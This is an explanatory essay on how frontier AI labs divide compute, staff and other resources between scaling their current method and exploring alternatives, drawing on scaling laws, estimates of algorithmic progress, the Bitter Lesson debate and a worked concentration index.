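# How AI lab reorganisations under scaling-focused leaders change which research gets resources

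## What an AI lab allocates, and what scaling means

AI researchers and executives disagree about whether a lab that merges its research groups under leaders committed to scaling gains focus or loses ideas it will later need. Scaling means improving a model mainly by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to a method that already works. The dispute is sharpest at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because their largest training runs cost so much that no company can try every idea at full size. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a research group of about fifty people, into Microsoft AI, a much larger division that builds models. John Langford, one of the group's founders, left, and in *The End of AI Frontiers* he described his new managers' philosophy as scaling, "and aggressively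 not research". Whether scaling and research exclude each other depends on how a lab makes a model and what its leaders allocate.

### How a frontier model is made

A developer begins by collecting and filtering training data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, a neural network processes this data and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

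Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The developer then connects the model to other software (a chat interface, web access, filters for harmful content), releases the result and keeps updating it.

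These stages draw on the same stock of compute, the processing capacity that a lab uses to train, test and run models. They also depend on one another. A language model that started reinforcement learning without pretraining would have so many possible outputs that it would almost never produce one that earned a reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide compute between the two stages, using small chess-playing models trained in the same sequence. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best division gave reinforcement learning 5% of the compute when the total was small and 32% when it was large. Results from chess models of that size are little guide to the right percentages for a commercial system, but every lab has to decide how to divide its compute between the stages.

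Researchers first try an idea on a small model, where a failure uses little compute. If the idea works, they repeat the test at larger sizes, since a gain on a small model may shrink or vanish on a big one. The lab then rehearses the main training run in what engineers call derisking runs. An idea that survives these goes into the main run, which produces the released model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) points out that it is usually feasible to train a very large model only once, so an idea that misses one main run has to wait for the next. *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how far coding agents have taken over daily work at OpenAI, reports that staff still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale.

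*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. OpenAI's total was about $5 billion, but that figure is based on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI, the research organisation behind both estimates, warns against treating it as completely reliable. The rest of the money paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (artificial training material, often the output of another model) and models that were never released. Much of this work prepares for the next large run rather than exploring new ideas, and the published figures do not separate it from work on rival methods.

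### What a scaling law predicts

Labs can plan such expensive runs because the results of small runs forecast the results of large ones. The quantity they forecast is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen; lower is better. A scaling law relates the loss L to the compute C:

L(C) = a + b·C^(−α)

The loss is the sum of a floor, a, that no amount of compute removes, and a part that shrinks as compute grows. The constant b sets the size of the shrinking part, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − a) = log b − α·log C, a straight line that is easy to extend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that α is small in many experiments with language models and that the law is a local, empirical fit whose slope varies with conditions.

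An invented example shows the effect of a small exponent. Suppose the floor is 1.5, α is 0.05 and b is 1, with compute measured in units of one small test run. The test run has a loss of 2.50. Ten times the compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and the loss falls to 2.39. Further tenfold increases bring it to 2.29, 2.21 and 2.13. The multiplier is the same each time, so a lab that has done the three smallest runs can forecast the loss of the two largest. But the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.109, while the fourth lowers it by only 0.077 and takes a thousand times as much extra compute. Halving the removable part would take about a million times the compute of the test run.

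The best-known public demonstration of forecasting a large model's performance from smaller runs is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, and without looking at partial results, the company accurately forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also forecast, mostly successfully, the share of programming problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a standard test, but conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

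Scaling-law forecasts have two limits that matter here. First, they get less accurate the further they extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the errors of one widely used loss formula grew as the gap in compute between the small runs and the large ones widened. Second, a scaling law is a forecast for one training recipe. The small runs behind the GPT-4 forecast, for example, used the same method as GPT-4 itself. A lab can't make this kind of forecast for a new architecture until someone has funded training runs that use it.

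*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Developers then built larger and larger models. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* showed that these models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a model a quarter of the size can be trained on four times the data with the same compute. The 2022 team tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model about four times its size trained with about the same compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier error to the 2020 team's reliance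 on results from early in training, before the runs had converged. The 2022 work led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which minimises loss for a fixed training budget but ignores what the model costs to run. Many developers now train small models on far more data than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

Since then, developers have also begun to scale reinforcement learning and inference (the compute that a model uses while it answers), and Bengio and colleagues attribute recent gains increasingly to these rather than to larger models alone. The new curves are harder to extrapolate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), forecasts were highly reliable up to about twice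 the compute in mathematics and varied more in coding and planning. That range is much smaller than GPT-4's factor of ten thousand, though the comparison is loose because success rates and losses are different measures. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even as OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A leader who believes in scaling therefore still has to decide how much compute to give to larger models, reinforcement learning and inference.

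### The five things that leaders allocate

A research path is a line of work with its own hypothesis about how to make progress, and a lab's main bet is the path that gets the largest share of its resources. Compute is the scarcest of those resources. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a syndicated Financial Times report. The next scarcest resource is staff, engineers as much as scientists. Langford recalls concluding in 2023 that one person with a clever idea would probably arrive late and convince nobody, because they could not assemble strong enough models to compare it with.

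Access to the shared codebase and data is less visible from outside. A working pretraining pipeline takes a lot of work to build, and Langford knew of at least four separate attempts to build one around Microsoft. A group that loses access to the shared pipeline, or to a cleaned and filtered dataset, must either build its own or test its ideas on something weaker.

Leaders also decide what researchers may publish. OpenAI's GPT-4 report withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Secrecy deprives researchers working on a lab's main research direction of some recognition. It can do more harm to unpopular research, because publishing is one of the few ways its supporters can win allies when their own managers are unconvinced.

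The last resource is a route into the product. Someone with authority has to agree to try the idea in a main training run and to ship the result. Langford gives the lack of such a route as one of two reasons for not returning to Microsoft Research, the company's older research arm. He could not get innovations used, or even seriously considered, while he worked in the division that trains the models, and he expected to do no better from outside it.

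A research path can keep all its staff and still fail because it lacks the other four resources. Suppose a new architecture made each unit of compute as effective as two. In the invented example above, that would lower the test run's loss from 2.50 to 2.47. The saving on a large run would be enormous, but the difference on a small run is slight, and careless tuning or ordinary variation between runs could hide it. To convince a sceptic, the team needs a well-tuned version of the existing method to compare against, repeated runs, and several model sizes to show that the gap persists. Below some level of compute and staff, which we can call the viability threshold, a team gets no convincing result at all. When it applies for resources again, it has no evidence to show, and a manager can reasonably refuse.

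People close to OpenAI described something like this to the Financial Times, saying that researchers outside language models often had requests for compute refused or received too little to validate their work. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's wider account and said that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and included hundreds of projects started by researchers. Both statements could be true, because a lab can fund hundreds of projects and still give many of them too little compute to validate their work. Counting projects or staff would not reveal this, which makes it harder to measure concentration, the rise in the share of resources that goes to one or a few paths.

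### Research that serves the method and research that would replace it

Scaling requires research of its own, and a lab that stopped all of that research would soon be unable to scale. Chinchilla was a research result that showed developers how to get a better model out of the same compute. OpenAI describes much of the GPT-4 project as building infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably at every size, which is also hard research. Langford himself says that in a scaling-only environment the main effort goes into getting, making and refining data.

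The dispute concerns research that would change the method. A rough test is how much a lab could keep if the project succeeded. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) can be used in the existing run without changing the architecture, the data or most of the code. A new training objective or architecture may invalidate the fitted curves and force engineers to rebuild the pipeline. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after its release, would disrupt the division between training and use that the whole sequence of stages depends on.

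AI Frontiers did both kinds of work. Among the projects Langford lists from its New York office, Dion3 improves an existing optimiser, Muon, and so serves the current method, while Next Latent is a different training objective. The Full Bandwidth Transformer changes the architecture so that the model works partly by recursion, but it remains a Transformer and could be classed as either kind. The clearest alternatives to the current method are dissenting programmes, whose hypotheses contradict an assumption of the main bet.

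Leaders can compare a data filter or an optimiser with the lab's existing curve and see within weeks whether it helps. A replacement for the current method needs its own curve, often produced with borrowed code that does not suit it, and it needs all five resources for longer before anyone can tell whether it was worth them. Langford thinks the scaling-only policy is misdirected, but he concedes that, for a business, the returns to scale are far more predictable than the returns to research.

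## Scaling-focused leadership and the argument for it

Scaling-focused leaders favour enlarging the lab's current method over testing a different one when the two compete for compute. Spending the chips on the current method would bring a fairly certain gain, whereas a new method can need months of compute before anyone can judge it. Suppose one team wants a thousand chips for a month to extend the reinforcement learning of the next flagship model, and another wants them to train a new architecture at three sizes. A scaling-focused leader would pick the first team nearly every time. Picking it once is not enough to show this focus, because the second team's proposal may simply have been weak.

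A leader focused on products rather than scaling might turn both teams down and use the chips to serve customers, or might choose the new architecture because it could lead to a cheaper chatbot.

Top-down management determines who chooses the research and doesn't by itself favour scaling. David Luan led engineering at OpenAI and later co-led Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Interviewed for Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he compared leading research to allocating a portfolio. He said he persuaded people to gather around a few good ideas, moved resources towards those that worked and disbanded some of the efforts that didn't. A leader with these powers could also use them to back an alternative to the Transformer, and researchers free to choose their own projects might all choose scaling.

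Optimism about AI also doesn't imply a belief in scaling. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company Safe Superintelligence, so he presumably expects AI to advance a long way. But *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

The argument for concentrating resources has four premises, which come from different people:

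1. Returns to scale are more predictable than returns to new ideas.
2. Nobody can divide a frontier training run, so a lab that spreads its compute evenly has no frontier run.
3. If one lab does not make the run, its rivals will.
4. General methods that make good use of compute tend to overtake specialised ones.

If all four claims hold, a lab should put most of its compute into one large run and the work to prepare for it, and its leaders are right to refuse requests that interfere with it. Predictability and generality are reasons to expect scaling to be worthwhile. The claims about indivisible runs and rivals matter only if it is, and they explain why a lab would then have to scale at full size and without delay.

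### Whether returns to scale are predictable

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is still the clearest support for this premise, and even Langford, who wants more research, accepts that returns to scale are easier to predict. In November 2026, OpenAI added newer evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of its pretraining progress. The paper reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss that scaling laws forecast, measured on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models less than 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% (a geometric average), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical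 problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year, although the difference in loss from GPT-4 looks modest.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of what models can do, has also risen steadily. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Data* (2026), a second-hand summary, puts the rise at about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 and 15.5 since, roughly linear in each period. GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A leader could reasonably plan around such a trend. However, the index includes gains from any source, and Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes the recent acceleration as "propped up by the establishment of reasoning models", so the trend after 2024 stayed linear partly because labs had found something new to scale.

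Pretraining alone has a less steady record. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that the models underlying ChatGPT were improving more slowly. OpenAI had meant a model code-named Orion to succeed GPT-4o, but its gains fell short and the company released it in early 2025 as GPT-4.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, citing a leak to The Information, attributes the shortfall to a shortage of good web data and to pretraining changes that worked on small models but failed on larger ones. GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi reads OpenAI's perplexity curve as nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and falling steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

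Defenders of scaling can point to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which attributes the flat years to two temporary limits: even the richest companies had run short of chips, and researchers had found cheaper ways than pretraining to turn compute into performance. The steep fall of 2026 fits that explanation. The curve itself may be misleading, though. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts code into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and an uncorrected curve would hide some progress. Zvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI concedes it had little held-out data.

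The premise holds in a narrower form. A lab can forecast a larger model's loss, but not nearly as well what the model will be useful for, or whether a cheaper route to the same usefulness will appear first. Pachocki himself writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The usefulness of new ideas is even harder to forecast, because they start with no curve to extrapolate from. But the premise concerns only how predictable the return is, and a predictable return may be small.

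### How much of the gain came from new methods

Researchers measure the contribution of better methods by how fast they reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Several estimates put the reduction at a factor of three or four a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: a halving every eight months from Epoch AI (about 2.8 times a year); a guess of about four times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and about three times a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five to ten times a year. It then reached its estimate of three by restricting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used families of Meta's Llama models and estimated a reduction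 of four to eight times a year, with one interval as wide as one to ten.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the figure far higher. Its weighted average is about 60 times a year and its median is 16, while its author expects about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Part of the gap is due to definition, because the essay measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls after someone first reaches it. A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes any later model look like a huge improvement. Without them, the commenter expects the method to agree with earlier work.

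Even in the moderate estimates, new methods account for about half of the growth in effective compute. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that software gains multiply effective compute by 6.3 each year and that growth in compute multiplies it by 4.5, for a combined factor of about 28. Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and software accounts for 55%. He also quotes an informal estimate of about 50% from Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI.

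Scaling-focused leaders can accept all of this. Much of the software gain comes from work that supports the current method, such as better data and better optimisers, and they fund that work. The disagreement over the estimates even helps their case, because researchers cannot agree within a factor of ten on how much new methods contributed in the past, so a manager has little hope of forecasting how much the next one will contribute.

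*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that process text one token after another. At a very small scale (10^15 arithmetic operations), all the innovations tested gave a combined efficiency gain of about 7.9 times. At 2023 compute levels, the estimated gain was about 3,360 times. The better balance between model size and data found with Chinchilla supplied a factor of 3.7 of that gain, and improvements that work equally well at every size supplied 2.6. Dividing these out leaves a factor of about 350 for the change of architecture, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The change of architecture was therefore the largest single source of the gain, and a small test would have shown only a small part of its benefit. The estimate for large models is an extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, a lab that judges new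 architectures by small runs alone will sometimes reject a very good one.

Reasoning models, a more recent case, are trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Decoder traces OpenAI's version to Q*, a model from late 2023 that reportedly solved mathematical problems it had not seen before. OpenAI later built o1 and o3, both on top of GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning had been prominent at the company long before that, in a project that played the video game Dota. In his interview with Latent Space, Luan called starting reinforcement learning from nothing a terrible way to make quick progress, since a language model can first copy what people already know. He expected the next advances to come from combining language models with reinforcement learning.

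Scaling arguably deserves part of the credit for reasoning models. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was already good at using written-out reasoning, and this motivated the work that produced them. Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities and reinforcement learning as a way to bring them out. He also concedes that written-out reasoning increases capabilities drastically without lowering the loss. A manager looking at the loss curve, OpenAI's main way of tracking pretraining, would therefore have seen no sign that this work was worth funding. Researchers had to try it to find out, and they needed a model that only scaling had made good enough.

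Pachocki attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and in smaller part to automation. He does not separate the research from the compute, and they may not be separable, because a better method often makes the next increase in compute worthwhile.

### One large run or many small ones

The invented scaling law from the previous section shows what a lab loses by dividing its compute. A run with 10,000 units reached a loss of 2.13. Ten runs with 1,000 units each would reach 2.21, and a lab cannot combine ten mediocre models into one good one. The gap of 0.08 is about the same as the gap OpenAI reports between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although losses on different data are not strictly comparable.

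Luan gives the best-known historical example. Google had invented the Transformer, owned far more compute than OpenAI and employed Noam Shazeer, who was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan worried every day that Google would get there first. He later moved to Google and concluded that the Brain Credit Marketplace, its system for allocating chips, had prevented it from doing so. Each researcher had credits to spend on chips, whose price depended on supply and demand. Anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, the company's own AI chips.

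This is the account of one participant, who was on the winning side at the time. Luan saw the credits from inside only after he had left OpenAI, so he is partly inferring their effect on Google's earlier work. His account also complicates the argument for concentration. He says that GPT really started at Google, where small groups of friends wrote papers on whatever they liked, and the Transformer was one of the results. OpenAI's focus let it exploit an idea that had come from a dispersed laboratory.

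Another problem is that the premise supports reserving a block of compute for a frontier run, which Google's credits made difficult, but gives no reason to deny other paths a share of the rest. Transformer quotes an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run that continued the trend of earlier GPT models would have used about half of them for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible", since the company also needed chips for experiments and for its users. That would be 12.5% of annual capacity, not far from the 9.6% of research compute that Denain and Wu attribute to OpenAI's final runs in 2024, although they measured against a smaller total. A frontier run therefore takes a very large share of a lab's chips while it lasts but a modest share over the year.

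The reply is that the compute outside the main training run is not all available for exploration either. OpenAI describes a path from an idea to the core training run in which a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Experiments that prepare the main run therefore compete with exploratory ones for the same chips, and a delay to the main run does more harm than a delay to any single experiment. This is a good argument for giving the preparatory experiments priority. The compute left for other research then depends on how many of them leaders consider necessary, and it is easy to keep finding more.

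### Whether rivals will make the run anyway

The leading labs' models were very close in performance in November 2026. Zvi reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind Astra on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Microsoft was not far behind in pretraining. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own evaluation data, using the same tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described this as in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI's newest models had already improved to below 0.8. With several companies this close, a lab that skipped a generation could expect to lose its place.

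But if rivals will make the run anyway, one more lab making a similar run adds little to what anyone learns. Luan feared that GPT-3 was duplicating Shazeer's work. Different research might be worth more to the field, and perhaps to the lab. Followers also need much less compute than leaders. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes among its puzzles how the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months, on less training compute. If catch-up progress is anywhere near MIRI's estimate of 20 times a year, a lab could work on something else for a year and then reach the old frontier with about a twentieth of the compute. The frontier would have moved by then, though, and a company that depends on selling the best model may not get its customers back.

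Leaders can also try to change what their rivals do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* announced that the company was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs while it responded to increasingly powerful cyber capabilities. Pachocki's November post proposed that developers agree not to train beyond a certain level, measured partly by perplexity, until they could understand and monitor their models better. If every large developer kept to such limits, no lab could justify a run by pointing to the others.

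So far the premise has held up against these efforts. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither the post nor the news coverage it had reviewed described another developer as agreeing to the limits. Microsoft supported publishing scores, a much smaller commitment. Anthropic's chief executive had called for pacing the frontier, but according to Zvi, the company's filing for its stock-market listing states that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Rivalry gives a lab a strong reason to have a competitive model, but it doesn't dictate the method. A lab that copies its rivals' main bet has also judged that no other method would compete.

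### General methods and *The Bitter Lesson*

The last premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that researchers still often cite in arguments about scaling. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers plan a project as if the available compute were fixed, so they improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress then plateaus. Compute becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method that relies on search or learning overtakes the carefully built one.

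His examples follow this pattern. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded twenty years later through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

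The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. People designed convolutional networks, the standard tool for recognising images, to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the architecture and assemble and label the training data. Brooks thought an honest comparison would count the total cost, including that labour and the electricity. Sutton had partly anticipated this objection. His essay allows that modern vision systems keep convolution and a few built-in invariances, but claims that they build in much less than their predecessors did and work much better. That is a defensible reading of the history, but it leaves a lot of room for research on which few things to build in, and such research produced the Transformer.

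Sutton himself does not accept the way scaling-focused labs use his essay. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel said that people cite the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton answered that these models do use massive computation, but that they also build in large amounts of human knowledge through text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. He argues that a language model has no goal in the world and gets no feedback in normal use on whether what it said was right, so it has nothing to learn from after training.

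Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, agreed that most future compute may go into learning from experience and asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point. Reinforcement learning on language models already builds on pretraining in this way, which is good evidence for his view. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to computation than to learning about the physical world. He granted that people can always start from human knowledge and add the scalable method later, but said this had always turned out badly in practice because they get locked into their first approach. After thinking it over, Patel maintained in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other.

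Neither man can settle this from past cases, since both predictions concern systems that do not exist yet. Their shared view matters more for how labs allocate compute. Both want general methods that improve with more of it, though they disagree about which method to start from. *The Bitter Lesson* gives a lab good reason to be wary of a hand-built system for one narrow task, but little reason to reject a new training objective or a continual learner that might use compute just as well. A leader who rejects those has to justify the decision with the premise about predictable returns.

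## Concentration: what it is and how to measure it

Whether a lab has turned away from other methods depends on how it spends its budget, which the announcement of a reorganisation rarely reveals. A lab can merge research groups, introduce a new chain of approval for compute, or lose alternative research without the other two happening, though the three are easily mistaken for one event.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

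Consolidation means merging separate research units into one. This can leave the research unchanged, for example if a company puts its Paris and Toronto laboratories under one name and one director, who lets every team keep its chips and projects and choose what to do next.

Centralisation means giving decisions about resources to fewer people. For example, a lab whose twenty team leaders used to divide the chips among themselves might give that job to a committee of two. If the committee keeps the division the team leaders had agreed on, the lab has centralised without changing what it works on.

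Concentration is a rise in the share of resources that goes to one or a few research paths. It can happen without any manager planning it. Under a system like Google's credits, a striking early result might persuade most researchers to pool their computing resources to work on one new architecture. Resources would then be more concentrated, even though the lab had merged no units and taken no decisions away from anyone. If its rivals were working on something else, the lab wouldn't have become more like them either.

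Convergence means that different labs choose the same main approach. For example, one lab might give 40% of its compute to Transformers and 20% to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. A rival might do the reverse. If the rival then swaps its two shares, the labs have converged, although the rival spreads its compute as widely as before. The field can therefore lose variety even if no lab becomes more concentrated. It can also stay varied when labs are highly concentrated, provided they concentrate on different things.

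Microsoft's transfer of AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI was by definition a consolidation. Whether it was also a concentration depends on where the group's compute and staff went afterwards.

### The effective number of paths

Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and the same sum works for a research budget. If s₁ is the share of compute that goes to the first path, s₂ the share of the second, and so on for N paths, then:

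H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

H is 1 when one path gets all the resources and 1/N when N paths have equal shares. The inverse, 1/H, is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of paths, meaning the number of paths with equal shares that would produce the same H.

Take an invented lab with 100 units of compute and five paths. A reorganisation follows, and the lab's total grows to 300 units.

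| Path | Units before | Share before | Units after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (main bet) | 40 | 40% | 240 | 80% |
| B | 20 | 20% | 24 | 8% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 18 | 6% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 12 | 4% |
| E | 10 | 10% | 6 | 2% |
| Herfindahl index | | 0.26 | | 0.65 |
| Effective number of paths | | 3.8 | | 1.5 |

The lab still formally has five paths, but its compute is now about as concentrated as if it had one and a half. Paths B and D nevertheless have more compute than before.

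The index depends heavily on how one divides research into paths. If path A is half pretraining and half reinforcement learning, and an executive counts these as two paths with 40% each, the effective number of paths after the reorganisation is 3.0 instead of 1.5. Both counts can be honest, so a comparison over time needs a fixed list of paths, preferably one drawn up before the reorganisation. The index also doesn't measure how much the paths differ. Five variations on the Transformer could give the same 0.26 as five rival theories of how to build AI.

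### The viability threshold

The index can't show which paths are above the viability threshold, the least compute and staff that can produce a convincing result. Leaving staff aside, suppose a team trains its new method at three sizes, using 1, 2 and 4 units of compute. It then trains the existing method at the same sizes for comparison and uses one more unit for repeat runs, so the test takes 15 units in all. Before the reorganisation, paths A, B and C each had enough compute for it. Afterwards, the lab's standard models are larger, and managers want evidence from runs three times as big. The same test now takes 45 units, and only path A has that much.

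An executive at this lab can truthfully say that it has not cut the total for research outside the main bet, because the four smaller paths still have 60 units between them. A researcher on path B can also truthfully say that the team could have tested its idea last year but can't today, even though its allowance has grown. The executive is comparing the budget with last year's, while the researcher is comparing it with what a convincing experiment now requires.

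Whether a path stays viable depends largely on how fast the compute it needs grows. If V is that threshold and T is the lab's total compute, a path is viable when its share is at least V/T. In the example, V and T both tripled, so the required share stayed at 15%, and any path that fell below it was no longer viable. If V had stayed at 15 units, the required share would have fallen to 5%, and paths A, B and C would all have remained viable, even though the index would have risen just as much.

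A tripling of the total is realistic, since Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Thresholds may not rise as fast, because better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of performance. The cost of a test would fall for a team that only had to match last year's models, but it will probably rise for a team that has to beat the current flagship's recipe at sizes its managers consider informative. Since leaders decide which test counts, they partly control the threshold.

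They can also lower it without moving any chips. If the main team let others use its own well-tuned runs as the comparison, the test in the example would take 24 units after the reorganisation instead of 45, and path B would have just enough compute to run it. Otherwise the lab could give each of the four smaller paths the full 45 units, leaving 120 for path A. Under the invented scaling law from the first section, halving path A's compute would raise the removable part of its loss by about 3.5%. The lab would get four more chances of finding a better method, but even a slightly worse flagship could lose it a lot of customers.

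### What is known about how labs divide compute

No frontier developer appears to have published how it divides compute among research paths, so outsiders cannot calculate the index for any of them. The available figures divide compute by purpose, into research, training and serving users.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024 from figures reported by The Information and The New York Times: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, amortised (spread across the accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them. On these numbers, about 74% of the compute spending went to research and development and 26% to serving users. The 26% leaves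 out what Microsoft presumably spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, research and development would come to $6 billion instead of $5 billion.

The figure of about $500 million for final training runs is Epoch AI's own estimate. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The run would have cost about $130 million with every input at its low value and nearly $1.2 billion with every input at its high value, though all three are unlikely to be off in the same direction. Even the upper figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work. Denain and Wu add that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Experiments therefore probably accounted for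 a smaller share of computation than of spending.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a newer estimate, that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. Research and development's share had fallen from about three quarters to a half, but its projected cost had nearly doubled, so the budget as a whole followed the same pattern as path B. At Anthropic, the share rose. The company published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. That is 66%, up from 52% a year earlier. The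 category includes the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, and the company doesn't disclose how it divides the spending between categories.

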